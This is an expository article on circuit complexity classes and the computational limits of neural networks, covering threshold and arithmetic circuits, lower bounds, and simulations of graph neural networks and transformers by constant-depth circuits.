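# Circuit complexity and the computational limits of neural networks with real-valued activations

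## Circuit families, complexity classes and neural networks

Circuit complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that measures the difficulty of a problem by the size and shape of the circuits that solve it. A circuit here is a mathematical object made of simple operations joined by wires, with no loops, so values enter at one end and a result comes out at the other. A neural network with a fixed number of layers has much the same form, so theorems about circuits can help determine what such a network can compute.

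Circuits resemble neural networks closely but not exactly, because neurons work with real numbers and the best-studied circuits work with bits. Arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply real numbers, match the usual mathematical definition of a network. Boolean circuits match a network when its inputs are bits or the machine rounds its numbers. Boolean circuit theory is older and supplies most of the terms used to state limits on networks.

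### Circuits and families of circuits

A Boolean circuit with n inputs is a directed graph without cycles. Its input vertices hold the bits x₁, …, xₙ. Every other vertex is a gate, which computes a fixed function of the bits on its incoming wires. A NOT gate flips a single bit, an AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. One gate is the output. The fan-in of a gate is the number of wires that enter it. The size of the circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Size is analogous to hardware and depth to time. If every gate fires as soon as its inputs are ready, a circuit of depth 5 finishes in five steps, regardless of its size.

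A single circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, but a question such as "is the number of ones odd?" applies to strings of any length. Theorists therefore study a circuit family, a sequence C₁, C₂, C₃, … in which Cₙ handles the inputs of length n. They focus on how the circuits grow with n because a single circuit is equivalent to a lookup table, as Liu (2025) points out in *Perfect diffusion is TC^0*. For inputs of length 20, a table of about a million rows can answer any yes-or-no question about the input. A family has polynomial size if the size of Cₙ is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n³, and it has constant depth if one number bounds the depth of every Cₙ.

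This definition allows the circuits in a family to be unrelated to one another. A family is uniform if a single algorithm with limited resources can generate Cₙ from n, and non-uniform otherwise.

### The classes and how they nest

A complexity class is a set of problems that circuits or programs of some restricted kind can solve. Four classes of circuit families matter most here.

| Class | Gates | Fan-in | Depth | Size |
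|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | NOT, AND, OR | any | constant | polynomial |
| TC0 | NOT, AND, OR, threshold | any | constant | polynomial |
| NC1 | NOT, AND, OR | at most 2 | proportional to log n | polynomial |
| P/poly | NOT, AND, OR | any | any | polynomial |

A threshold gate has a weight wᵢ for each incoming wire and a threshold t, and it outputs 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ ≥ t. Many authors instead define TC0 with majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1, and this gives the same class. For example, a majority gate that receives six bits and two constant ones outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the six bits are 1, since at least four of its eight inputs are then 1. A weight of 3 can be replaced by three copies of the wire. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that a single threshold gate may require weights of exponential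 size, which makes copying wires impractical, but by a standard theorem a small constant-depth circuit of majority gates can replace even such a gate.

Unlike the other classes, P is defined by programs. It contains the problems that an ordinary algorithm (formally, a Turing machine) solves in polynomial time. One can unroll such an algorithm's run on inputs of length n into a polynomial-size circuit, so P lies inside P/poly. The converse is false, because P/poly also contains problems that no program can decide. The standard example, given by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, is any undecidable set of strings made only of ones. There is only one such string of each length n, so Cₙ can have the right answer for it wired in.

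The circuit classes form a chain:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ P/poly

If all families are uniform in a suitable sense, the chain ends in P instead of P/poly.

Only the middle step, showing that TC0 is contained in NC1, takes any thought. It requires counting with gates of fan-in 2 in logarithmic depth. A constant-depth block of two-input gates can turn three binary numbers into two with the same sum, one holding the column sums and the other the carries. Each round of this removes about a third of the numbers, so n numbers are reduced to two after a number of rounds proportional to log n, and an ordinary fast adder then adds those two. A TC0 circuit has a constant number of layers of threshold gates, so replacing each layer in this way keeps the total depth proportional to log n.

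The only inclusion in the chain known to be strict is that of AC0 in TC0. Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed in the early 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd. AC0 circuits cannot compute majority either, but circuits with threshold gates can compute both. Sorting and integer multiplication also lie in TC0 but outside AC0, as Strobl and colleagues record. Most specialists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but the question is open. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) list even whether uniform TC0 equals P as open. Exponential lower bounds are known for AC0, but the results for general circuits "remain far from satisfactory", according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026).

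The AI-generated proofs of 2026 have not changed this. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for arithmetic circuits. Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result does not imply the corresponding Boolean separation and offers no technique for separating the traditional classes.

### Parity of four bits

Parity shows what threshold gates add. To compute the parity of four bits, let s be the number of ones among them. The first layer has four threshold gates, T₁ to T₄, with all weights equal to 1, where Tₖ outputs 1 if s is at least k. The second layer is a single threshold gate that takes T₁ to T₄ as inputs, with weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and threshold 1.

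| s | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ | T₄ | T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is 1 exactly when s is odd. The circuit has five gates and depth 2, and the same design for n bits needs n + 1 gates and still has depth 2. The design also works for any other function whose value f(s) depends only on the number of ones, s. If each Tₖ has weight f(k) − f(k−1), the weighted sum plus f(0) equals f(s).

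Without threshold gates, parity can be computed as an OR of ANDs. Each AND must depend on all n bits, because if it ignored one, flipping that bit would change the parity but leave the AND at 1. So each AND accepts a single string, and the circuit needs one AND for every string with an odd number of ones. That is 8 ANDs for four bits and about 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred, where the threshold circuit uses 101 gates. Extra layers help, but no constant number of them reduces the size to a polynomial. The proof fixes most of the inputs at random. Gates near the inputs then tend to become simple enough to remove a layer, while the function on the remaining bits is still parity or its negation. Repeating this step leaves a shallow circuit that is too small to compute parity on the bits that remain.

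### Three architectures

A neuron takes numbers x₁, …, xₘ and computes

y = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b)

where the weights wᵢ and the bias b are numbers that training adjusts, and σ is the activation function. Common choices for σ are ReLU, which is max(z, 0), and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A feedforward network arranges neurons in layers, each of which reads the outputs of earlier ones. If σ is the step function, which gives 1 for z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, the neuron *is* a threshold gate. This is no coincidence. Theorists introduced TC0 in the 1980s partly as a model of neural networks, and Liu goes as far as to describe a family of feedforward networks with a constant number of layers as "essentially" a TC0 circuit family.

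"Essentially" covers a gap when the activation function is not a step. In one direction the gap is easy to close. If z is a whole number, then ReLU(z − k + 1) − ReLU(z − k) is 1 when z ≥ k and 0 when it is not, so two ReLU neurons do the work of a threshold gate. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* uses a gadget of this sort to show that ReLU networks are at least as powerful as threshold circuits. Applied to parity of four bits, and after merging terms, it gives a network with four hidden neurons:

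ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3)

For s = 3 this gives 3 − 4 + 2 − 0 = 1, as required. Converting a network into a circuit is harder than the reverse, because a ReLU neuron can output a number of any magnitude, while a gate outputs one bit.

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as vertices and bonds as edges, and works by message passing. Each vertex v holds a vector hᵥ, which initially describes its label. In each layer, every vertex adds up its neighbours' vectors and combines the sum with its own vector, typically as hᵥ′ = σ(A hᵥ + B Σ hᵤ + c), where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v, σ acts on each coordinate, and all vertices share the matrices A and B and the vector c. After L layers, a vertex has received information from vertices up to L edges away. To classify the whole graph, the network adds up the final vectors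 of all vertices and applies a small feedforward network to the total.

A transformer encoder reads a string of n symbols, or tokens. It turns the token at position i into a vector xᵢ, which is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the position. Each layer then mixes information between positions by a step called attention. From every xᵢ the layer computes, by multiplication with three learned matrices, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score of position j as seen from position i is

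sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

with d the length of the key vectors. Softmax attention turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

Average hard attention uses a cruder rule. Let Mᵢ be the set of positions at which the score sᵢⱼ is highest. Then

αᵢⱼ = 1/|Mᵢ| if j is in Mᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

With scores 2, 2 and 0, softmax attention gives weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, while average hard attention gives ½, ½ and 0. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant brings the softmax weights closer to the average hard attention weights. Practitioners use softmax, but theorists often prefer average hard attention because it avoids the exponential, and some have argued that trained transformers come close to it.

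Under either rule, position i receives the weighted sum αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢₙvₙ, multiplied by one more matrix. The layer adds this to xᵢ, applies a small ReLU network at each position separately, and adds the network's output to its input. A layer usually runs several of these attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Transformers used in practice also rescale the vectors between steps (layer normalisation). Kolaitis and Sengupta omit this from their formulas but warn that it can change what a transformer can express quite drastically.

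### Recognising a language

In this field, a language is a set of strings, such as all bit strings with an odd number of ones. A network recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects every other string, at all lengths. A transformer encoder computes p = σ(w · xₙ + b), where σ is the sigmoid and xₙ is the final vector at the last position, and accepts if p is at least ½. This happens exactly when w · xₙ + b is at least 0, so the decision is another threshold test.

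A transformer can count easily. If all the queries are zero, every score is 0 and every weight is 1/n. If the value at each position is the input bit there, attention then returns s/n, where s is the number of ones. Comparing this fraction with ½ decides majority. Since majority is not in AC0, a single attention head with exact arithmetic already goes beyond AC0, and TC0 is a natural candidate for a class that contains the whole network.

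A feedforward network has a fixed number of input neurons, so recognising a language takes a family of networks, one for each input length n, with a common bound on the depth and a polynomial bound on the number of neurons. Graph neural networks and transformers need no such family, because they use the same weights for inputs of every size. Designers fix the number of layers before training, so a longer input increases the width of the computation but not its depth. For a string of length n, a transformer with L layers and H heads per layer computes LHn² attention scores, so doubling the length quadruples the number of scores. Such a transformer is therefore equivalent to a family of circuits, one for each n, with constant depth and polynomial size, except that the wires carry real numbers rather than bits.

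### What an upper bound asserts

An upper bound on a kind of network is a theorem that every language such networks recognise belongs to a certain class. For example, encoders with softmax or average hard attention that store each number in O(log n) bits recognise only languages in TC0; Kolaitis and Sengupta collect several results of this form. It follows that if a language is outside TC0, no choice of weights makes such an encoder right on all strings. Applying a bound in this way requires a language that provably lies outside the class. Parity is provably outside AC0, but most natural candidates for TC0 are known to lie outside it only if certain unproved separations between complexity classes hold.

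The theorem leaves the converse open, and some networks fall well short of their upper bound. Encoders whose attention picks out a single position recognise only languages in AC0, but Barceló and colleagues found languages in AC0 that these encoders cannot recognise. A bound on what weights can express also does not predict what a network will learn in training. Chiang and Cholak built a softmax transformer by hand that recognises parity, but the transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained failed to learn it even on strings of 2 to 50 bits. A bound for a single pass through the network does not apply to a model that writes out intermediate text and reads it back, because each new token adds another pass and therefore more depth.

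An upper bound concerns growth as the input length n increases. On its own, it does not give the length at which a particular network must start to fail, or the share of inputs on which it will. This gives some weight to the objection that real models have a maximum input length, and that below any maximum all languages are finite and therefore in AC0. Strobl and colleagues reply that the maximum keeps growing and that some theoretical findings seem to show up at modest lengths. Their example is the trouble with parity, which does little to show that TC0 bounds matter in practice, since parity is in TC0. A better reply is that the circuits for these finite languages may be lookup tables. A table for inputs of 300 bits has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no network could store it.

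## Constant-depth arithmetic circuits over the real numbers

Arithmetic circuits can be used to study a network's computations on real numbers without first choosing how a computer should store those numbers. Barlag, Strieker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Graph Neural Networks and Arithmetic Circuits* that going directly from networks to Boolean circuits mixes up two issues and obscures what the networks can do.

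### Three classes by fan-in

An arithmetic circuit has inputs, constant gates that each supply a fixed real number, and gates for addition and multiplication. Subtraction doesn't require a separate gate type, since x − y = x + (−1)·y. Size, depth and circuit families have the same meaning as for Boolean circuits. Each constant gate adds one to the circuit's size, whatever number it supplies. Unless a uniformity condition forbids it, Cₙ may contain a number as large as 2^(2ⁿ), or one whose digits encode the answers to an undecidable problem.

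*Average Attention Transformers and Arithmetic Circuits* (Ehrmuth and Strieker, 2026) distinguishes three classes of functions by the number of wires that may enter a gate in circuit families of constant depth and polynomial size.

| Class | Fan-in of addition | Fan-in of multiplication | A function in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNC0 | 2 | 2 | x₁x₂ + x₃ |
| FSAC0 | any | 2 | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ |
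| FAC0 | any | any | x₁x₂⋯xₙ |

Each class is strictly larger than the one above it, as the examples in the last column prove. If every gate has two inputs, the output of a circuit of depth d depends on at most 2^d of the input numbers. The sum of n numbers depends on all of them, so no constant depth suffices for every n, and the sum is not in FNC0. Addition never raises the degree of a polynomial and a binary multiplication at most doubles it, so a circuit of depth d with binary multiplication gates has degree at most 2^d. The product x₁x₂⋯xₙ has degree n, so it is not in FSAC0. A balanced tree of binary gates computes either function in depth about log₂ n.

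The middle class fits neural networks well because a neuron adds up many terms, each the product of only two numbers, and every entry of a matrix product is computed the same way.

### Degree and continuity

Every gate in such a circuit computes a polynomial in the inputs, because sums and products of polynomials are polynomials. Polynomials are continuous, and a continuous function on all of ℝⁿ that takes only the values 0 and 1 must be constant. So an FAC0 circuit can decide a question about real inputs only if the answer is the same for every input of a given length. Transformers with hard attention can compute discontinuous functions, so Ehrmuth and Strieker add further gates.

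The polynomials also have limited degree. In a circuit of size s, no gate has more than s inputs, so each layer multiplies the degree by at most s, and a circuit of depth d has degree at most s^d. If s is at most n^k, the degree is at most n^(kd), which is polynomial in n, so x₁^(2ⁿ) is not in FAC0. For example, with 100 inputs, size 100² and depth 3, the degree is at most 10¹², while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. Repeated squaring computes x₁^(2ⁿ) with only n multiplications, but each one uses the result of the previous one, so the circuit has depth n.

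### Activation functions as gates

Barlag, Strieker and colleagues bring circuits closer to networks by allowing extra gates with one input. If A is a set of functions from real numbers to real numbers, FAC0 with gates A is the class of functions computed by FAC0 circuits that may also use the functions in A as gates. The network's activation function becomes a type of gate, and the power of the class can depend heavily on which function is chosen. For example, a constant-depth circuit with exponential and logarithm gates can compute x^(2ⁿ) for positive x as exp(2ⁿ · ln x), because it can hold 2ⁿ as a constant.

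The sign function has the value 1 for positive numbers, 0 for zero and −1 for negative numbers. It is interchangeable with the step function H, which is 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, since H(x) = sign(sign(x) + 1) and sign(x) = H(x) − H(−x). One multiplication then gives

ReLU(x) = x · H(x)

so every circuit with ReLU gates has an equivalent with sign gates whose size and depth are larger by at most a constant factor. Sign gates provide logic as well. The expression H(−(x − y)²) is 1 exactly when x = y. On the values 0 and 1, multiplication is AND, the sign of a sum is OR, and 1 − x is NOT.

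ReLU gates cannot replace sign gates, because any combination of ReLU, addition and multiplication is continuous, while the sign function jumps at zero. FAC0 with ReLU gates is therefore strictly smaller than FAC0 with sign gates.

This gap is narrow, however. The expression ReLU(kx + 1) − ReLU(kx) is 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 for x ≤ −1/k, so it differs from the step function only on an interval of width 1/k. Since the circuits can use any constant, k can be arbitrarily large. If a circuit must be correct on only finitely many inputs of each length, such as all strings of n bits, each step gate receives finitely many values, and a large enough k lets this expression replace every step gate. The two classes differ only when inputs can come arbitrarily close to a threshold.

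ReLU circuits are also more powerful than feedforward ReLU networks. Feedforward networks multiply their inputs only by fixed weights, so they compute piecewise linear functions and cannot compute xy exactly. An arithmetic circuit can compute it with one multiplication gate. Attention multiplies two computed quantities, a query and a key, so multiplication gates exaggerate the power of transformers less than that of feedforward networks.

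### Lower bounds for constant depth

The degree argument excludes only polynomials of very high degree. It is much harder to show that constant-depth circuits cannot compute some polynomial of low degree. Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas (2021) proved this in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds Against Low-Depth Algebraic Circuits*, about forty years after the first strong bounds for constant-depth Boolean circuits. Until then, the best lower bound for depth-3 circuits computing an explicit polynomial was slightly less than cubic in the number of variables.

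Their polynomial, iterated matrix multiplication (IMM), is the top left entry of the product of d matrices. Each matrix is n × n and has a separate variable for each entry, so there are N = dn² variables in total. For two 2 × 2 matrices A and B, the polynomial is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. A deep circuit can compute IMM easily by multiplying the matrices one after another, using about dn³ multiplications.

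Let Δ be the product-depth of a circuit, which is the largest number of multiplication gates on any path. Limaye and colleagues proved that if d is at most (log n)/100, any circuit of product-depth Δ for IMM has size at least

n^(d^ε), where ε = exp(−O(Δ))

For constant Δ, ε is a positive constant, though it shrinks quickly as Δ grows. The exponent d^ε therefore grows without limit with d, and the circuit size exceeds every fixed power of n. At product-depth 1 the bound is n^(Ω(√d)), which matches the best known circuits. Setting some of the variables to 0 or 1 turns a circuit for many matrices into one for fewer, so a superpolynomial bound holds for any d that grows with n and is at most polynomial in n. The product of n n × n matrices is therefore outside FAC0.

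Every monomial of IMM contains exactly one variable from each matrix. The proof first converts an arbitrary circuit into one in which every gate respects this pattern. The conversion doubles the product-depth and increases the size polynomially, with an additional factor of d^(O(d)). Earlier lower bounds for circuits of this restricted form were f(d) times a polynomial in N, and the increase in size cancelled them out. In the new bound the exponent of n grows with d, so the bound is still large enough after the conversion to apply to arbitrary circuits.

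The rest of the argument is about matrix rank, and a small case shows how it works. A polynomial in variables a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ has a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the coefficient of aᵢbⱼ. The product of a weighted sum of the a's and a weighted sum of the b's has a matrix of rank at most 1, while a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ has the identity matrix, which has rank n. The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks, so writing a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ as a sum of such products requires at least n of them.

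For d sets of variables, the method assigns some sets to the rows of a matrix and the rest to the columns. Nisan and Wigderson used it in 1995, and Limaye and colleagues later applied it to sets of different sizes. Each factor of a product then tends to have a matrix that is far from square. Because a matrix's rank cannot exceed its shorter side, a shallow circuit loses rank at its multiplication gates.

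The same technique gives a depth hierarchy. For every constant Γ ≥ 2, there is a polynomial that has a circuit of depth Γ and size s, but every circuit of depth Γ − 1 that computes it has size superpolynomial in s.

Forbes later extended the constant-depth bounds to finite fields. Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity*, counted these results among the strongest unconditional bounds for algebraic circuits, and gave a conditional reason why such rank arguments would not extend to circuits of unrestricted depth. Proofs for unrestricted depth soon followed by another route, separating VP from VNP. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, derives VP ≠ VNP over every field from a bound on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with k indices. If each index takes n values, the exponent of n in the circuit size for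 the hardest tensors grows at least in proportion to √k, so no fixed power of n bounds the circuit size for all k.

Over the reals, VP ≠ VNP implies that no polynomial-size arithmetic circuit of any depth computes the permanent, which is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus. The theorem on IMM is still needed to show that restricting small circuits to constant depth limits what they can compute, because IMM has small deep circuits but no small constant-depth ones.

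### Why sign and ReLU gates do not help

Limaye and colleagues consider circuits that only add and multiply, whereas neural networks also have activation functions. An elementary argument shows that sign and ReLU activations give no advantage in computing a polynomial exactly on all real inputs.

Suppose a circuit with addition, multiplication, sign and ReLU gates computes a polynomial P at every point of ℝⁿ. Choose any ball of inputs and go through the sign and ReLU gates in order, starting nearest the inputs. The first such gate receives a polynomial q. If q is the zero polynomial, the gate outputs 0. Otherwise q is nonzero at some point of the ball, and by continuity it keeps its sign throughout a smaller ball around that point. There a sign gate outputs a constant, 1 or −1, and a ReLU gate outputs q or 0. Replacing the gate with a constant or a wire therefore doesn't change what the circuit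 computes on the smaller ball.

The next gate then also receives a polynomial, so the same step applies to it. After all the replacements, a ball remains on which the original circuit agrees with a circuit that only adds and multiplies and is no larger or deeper. Let Q be the polynomial this simpler circuit computes. Q and P agree on the ball, so all their derivatives agree at its centre, which means they are the same polynomial and the simpler circuit computes P everywhere.

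The expression sign(x) · (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) computes x. For x > 0, the three gates output 1, x and 0, so the expression reduces to 1 · (x + 0) = x. This simplification is valid only for positive x, but the resulting polynomial, x, is correct for all x.

It follows that IMM requires superpolynomial size at constant depth even with sign and ReLU gates, and that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size still cannot compute x₁^(2ⁿ). The depth hierarchy also holds, since the replacements never add depth. The permanent remains hard for polynomial-size circuits with these gates at any depth. The same proof covers every activation function made of finitely many polynomial pieces, with a small circuit in place of the wire. The proof fails for the sigmoid, which is not a polynomial on any interval.

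The bound applies only to computing IMM exactly on all real inputs. It does not cover a network that approximates IMM on a bounded region, or a circuit that only has to be correct on bits, where x² equals x and so many different polynomials describe the same function.

### P and NC over the reals

Cucker (1992) proved in *P_ℝ ≠ NC_ℝ* that P and NC differ over the reals. Whether they differ in the Boolean setting is a famous open problem. P over the reals contains the sets that a Blum–Shub–Smale machine decides in polynomial time. Such a machine stores a real number in each register and performs an arithmetic operation or a comparison in one step. NC over the reals allows circuit depth to grow slowly with n. It contains the sets that polynomial-size circuits with sign gates and fan-in 2 decide in depth (log n)^i for some constant i.

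A variant of the ball argument shows why. Consider the inputs (x₁, …, xₙ) that satisfy x₂ = x₁^(2ⁿ). A machine can check this condition by starting with x₁, squaring n times, and comparing the result with x₂. Now suppose a circuit of depth D with fan-in 2 decides it. Fix the other inputs at 0 and follow the sign gates along a short arc of the curve x₂ = x₁^(2ⁿ). If the polynomials entering these gates that are not identically zero were all nonzero at some point of the arc, they would keep their signs in a small disc around that point, and the circuit would give the same answer just off the curve as on it.

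So some nonzero polynomial q that enters a sign gate vanishes along an arc of the curve x₂ = x₁^(2ⁿ). Then q(t, t^(2ⁿ)) is 0 for infinitely many t, and hence for all t. This makes q a multiple of x₂ − x₁^(2ⁿ), so its degree is at least 2ⁿ. But binary gates in depth D produce polynomials of degree at most 2^D, so D is at least n, which is more than any power of log n.

The proof depends on the rule that one step can handle a number of any size. If x₁ = 2, the n-th squaring gives 2^(2ⁿ), which has 2ⁿ + 1 binary digits, so a machine that works with bits cannot write it down in polynomial time. Cucker's theorem therefore leaves the Boolean question open. But the separation does not rely only on such large powers. Léchine, in *Revisiting Mulmuley*, proves that algebraic circuits with fan-in 2 and depth polynomial in log n cannot solve maximum flow, the problem of how much can pass through a network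 of pipes with given capacities. The maximum flow is a minimum of sums of capacities, so it is piecewise linear. Léchine's proof starts from the fact that such circuits compute piecewise polynomials of low degree.

Two research traditions use the term "algebraic circuits" differently. In *Logical Characterizations of Algebraic Circuit Classes over Integral Domains*, Barlag, Chudigiewitsch and Gaube (2023) contrast circuits that can compare numbers with Leslie Valiant's circuits, which cannot. Cucker's methods can be used to show that, with comparisons, raising the permitted depth from (log n)^i to (log n)^(i+1) yields a larger class. In Valiant's setting, everything in VP already has circuits of depth about (log n)². Comparison gates explain only part of this difference. VP also admits only polynomials whose degree is polynomial in n, which excludes the high powers that separate the depths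 over the reals.

### A description in first-order logic

Immerman showed that the problems in Boolean AC0 are exactly those that first-order logic can express, in a version of the theorem suited to the uniformity of the circuits. *A Logical Characterization of Constant-Depth Circuits over the Reals* (Barlag and Vollmer, 2020) proves a counterpart for arithmetic circuits with sign gates. Each input is a real structure, which is a finite set with functions that assign real numbers to its elements or to tuples of them. In a weighted graph, for example, the set contains the vertices, and a function gives the weight w(x, y) of the edge from x to y. The circuit receives all these numbers as a list in a fixed order.

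Formulas may add and multiply the numbers, take signs, and test for equality and order. They may use "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀). The quantifiers range only over the finite set, never over the real numbers. Barlag, Chudigiewitsch and Gaube give an example that also uses a rule for sums:

∃x ∀y (x ≠ y → Σₐ w(x, a) > 2 · Σ_b w(y, b))

This formula is true if some vertex has more than twice the total outgoing weight of any other vertex.

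Each part of the formula becomes a layer of gates. For a graph with u vertices, the circuit has u² inputs. One addition gate per vertex computes its total outgoing weight, and a comparison for each pair of different vertices outputs 1 or 0. "For all y" becomes a multiplication gate for each x, which multiplies the comparison results and outputs 1 exactly when every comparison holds. "There is an x" becomes an addition gate that sums over x, followed by a sign gate that turns any positive total into 1. The depth is the same for every u, and the number of gates grows in proportion to u².

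For the reverse translation, from circuits to formulas, Barlag and Vollmer copy parts of the circuit until it is a tree above its inputs and all paths to a given gate have equal length. At constant depth, this copying keeps the size polynomial. They number the gates by tuples of elements of the finite set and use extra functions to describe each gate's type, its constant, and which gates feed into it. The formula is built level by level from the inputs to the output, with the term for a gate's value referring to values on the level below. Its length depends only on the depth of the circuit, so the same formula works for all input lengths, while the extra functions change with n. If a machine over the real numbers can compute these functions quickly, the circuit family is uniform.

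Barlag and Vollmer's original theorem leaves out the rules for sums and products over the finite set, on the grounds that arbitrary extra functions can replace them. This is a weak point because the sum of the input numbers depends on the input, and an extra function that could depend on the input could hold the final answer. Barlag, Chudigiewitsch and Gaube fix the extra functions for each input length and include both rules in the theorem. They prove it for every infinite integral domain with an order, such as the integers.

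The rule for sums does add power. Without it, a formula of fixed length compares terms that each involve a bounded number of inputs. But a formula that decides whether x₁ + … + xₙ = 0 must test a nonzero polynomial that vanishes whenever this sum is zero, by the same reasoning as for Cucker's theorem. Any such polynomial is a multiple of x₁ + … + xₙ and so involves all n inputs.

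## Graph neural networks and transformers as arithmetic circuits

The limits of constant-depth arithmetic circuits apply to a neural network only if such circuits can compute everything the network computes. Barlag and colleagues proved in 2024 that these circuits can do so for graph neural networks, and Ehrmuth and Strieker proved the same in 2026 for transformers with average hard attention. Both papers also prove an unusual converse, in which the network receives a circuit as input and evaluates it.

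### Circuit graph neural networks

Standard graph neural networks add up the neighbours' vectors at each vertex, but some variants take their product or mean instead. To cover all these variants at once, Barlag and colleagues let each vertex run an arithmetic circuit. Their circuit graph neural network has a fixed number of layers, and each layer consists of a circuit family C and an activation function σ. A vertex v with neighbours u₁, …, uₖ updates its value by

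hᵥ′ = σ(C(hᵥ, hᵤ₁, …, hᵤₖ))

using the member of the family that has k + 1 inputs. The circuit families are those of FAC0. The values can be vectors of a fixed length, but single numbers are enough to explain the proofs.

A vertex's neighbours have no particular order, so the circuit must give the same result whatever order they are listed in. It may treat only the first input, the vertex's own value, differently from the others. A function f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) is tail-symmetric if permuting x₂, …, xₙ never changes its value. For example, x₁ + 3x₂x₃x₄ is tail-symmetric, but x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is not. The circuits cannot divide, but they can still compute the mean of the neighbours' values because the circuit for k neighbours can contain 1/k as a constant.

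Standard networks are a special case of these networks, so upper bounds also hold for them, but lower bounds may not. A standard vertex cannot, for instance, multiply its neighbours' values together.

### From network to circuit

The circuit receives a graph with n vertices as n² + n numbers. The first n² are the entries mᵥᵤ of the adjacency matrix, where mᵥᵤ is 1 if an edge joins v and u and 0 otherwise. The other n are the vertices' values hᵤ. If a layer adds up the neighbours' values, the sum at v is Σ mᵥᵤhᵤ over all vertices u. One level of multiplication gates and one of addition gates compute this sum for every vertex at once, so a constant number of such layers has constant depth.

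The general case is harder because a vertex's circuit depends on its number of neighbours, which varies with the input. The simulation first computes the number of neighbours, k = Σ mᵥᵤ, and moves the neighbours' values to the front of the list. It then runs the vertex circuits for all possible numbers of neighbours in parallel, multiplies each result by a test that is 1 for the correct number and 0 for the others, and adds the products.

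Testing whether k = j seems to require a sign gate, since FAC0 circuits compute only continuous functions. But k is always a whole number from 0 to n − 1, and on these numbers the polynomial

∏ (k − b)/(j − b), with b running over the numbers from 0 to n − 1 except j,

is 1 at k = j and 0 everywhere else. Its values at fractions don't matter. Similar polynomials make the comparisons that sort the neighbours to the front. Their degree grows with n, so the proof needs multiplication gates with any number of inputs.

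So if A contains every activation function the network uses, every function the network computes is in FAC0 with gates A. The lower bound for iterated matrix multiplication therefore applies to networks whose only activation functions are ReLU and sign. No such network of polynomial size can exactly multiply n matrices of size n × n, no matter where the matrix entries are placed on the graph.

Barlag and colleagues conclude that scaling up these networks isn't enough to take them beyond the class. They would need more complex computations in the vertices, or recursion.

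### From circuit to network

For the converse, the network's input is the circuit's graph, with a vertex for each gate and an edge for each wire. The vertices of input gates start with the input values, and every other vertex starts with its gate's unique number. Layer i of the network evaluates the gates at depth i.

The circuit must first be in path-length normal form, where all paths from an input to an output have the same length and every gate between them feeds exactly one other gate. Barlag and colleagues convert a circuit to this form by copying any gate that feeds several others, along with everything that leads into it, and lengthening short paths with single-input addition gates. The circuit's size remains polynomial if its depth is constant.

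Their example has inputs 6, 9 and 5 and computes (6 + 9) × 5. In normal form, the 5 passes through a one-input addition gate, called the delay gate below. Suppose the addition gate is number 1, the multiplication gate 2, the delay gate 3 and the output gate 4.

| | Addition | Delay | Multiplication | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| After layer 1 | 6 + 9 + 2 − 2 = 15 | 5 + 2 − 2 = 5 | 2 | 4 |
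| After layer 2 | – | – | 15 × 5 × 4 / 4 = 75 | 4 |
| After layer 3 | – | – | – | 75 |

The corrections are necessary because the graph's edges have no direction, so a vertex also receives the value of the gate it feeds. The addition vertex receives 6, 9 and the multiplication gate's number, 2, so it subtracts the 2. The multiplication vertex similarly divides out the output gate's number. A lookup table inside the layer's circuit gives each vertex the number to remove and its own gate's type and depth. Polynomials like the one above compare the vertex's value with the gate numbers in the table.

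These polynomials are correct only when the vertex still holds a gate number. A vertex that already holds a result such as 15 gets a meaningless new value in the next layer, which the table marks with a dash. Path-length normal form makes this harmless, because the only gate that uses the 15 reads it in that same layer, before it changes.

The lookup table lists the gates of one particular circuit Cₙ, so this construction in effect builds a separate network for each n. If each label instead listed the types of all the gates on the way to the output, a vertex could compute its gate's depth and type, and the label to remove. Constant depth and finitely many gate types allow only finitely many such labels, so a single network could handle the whole family.

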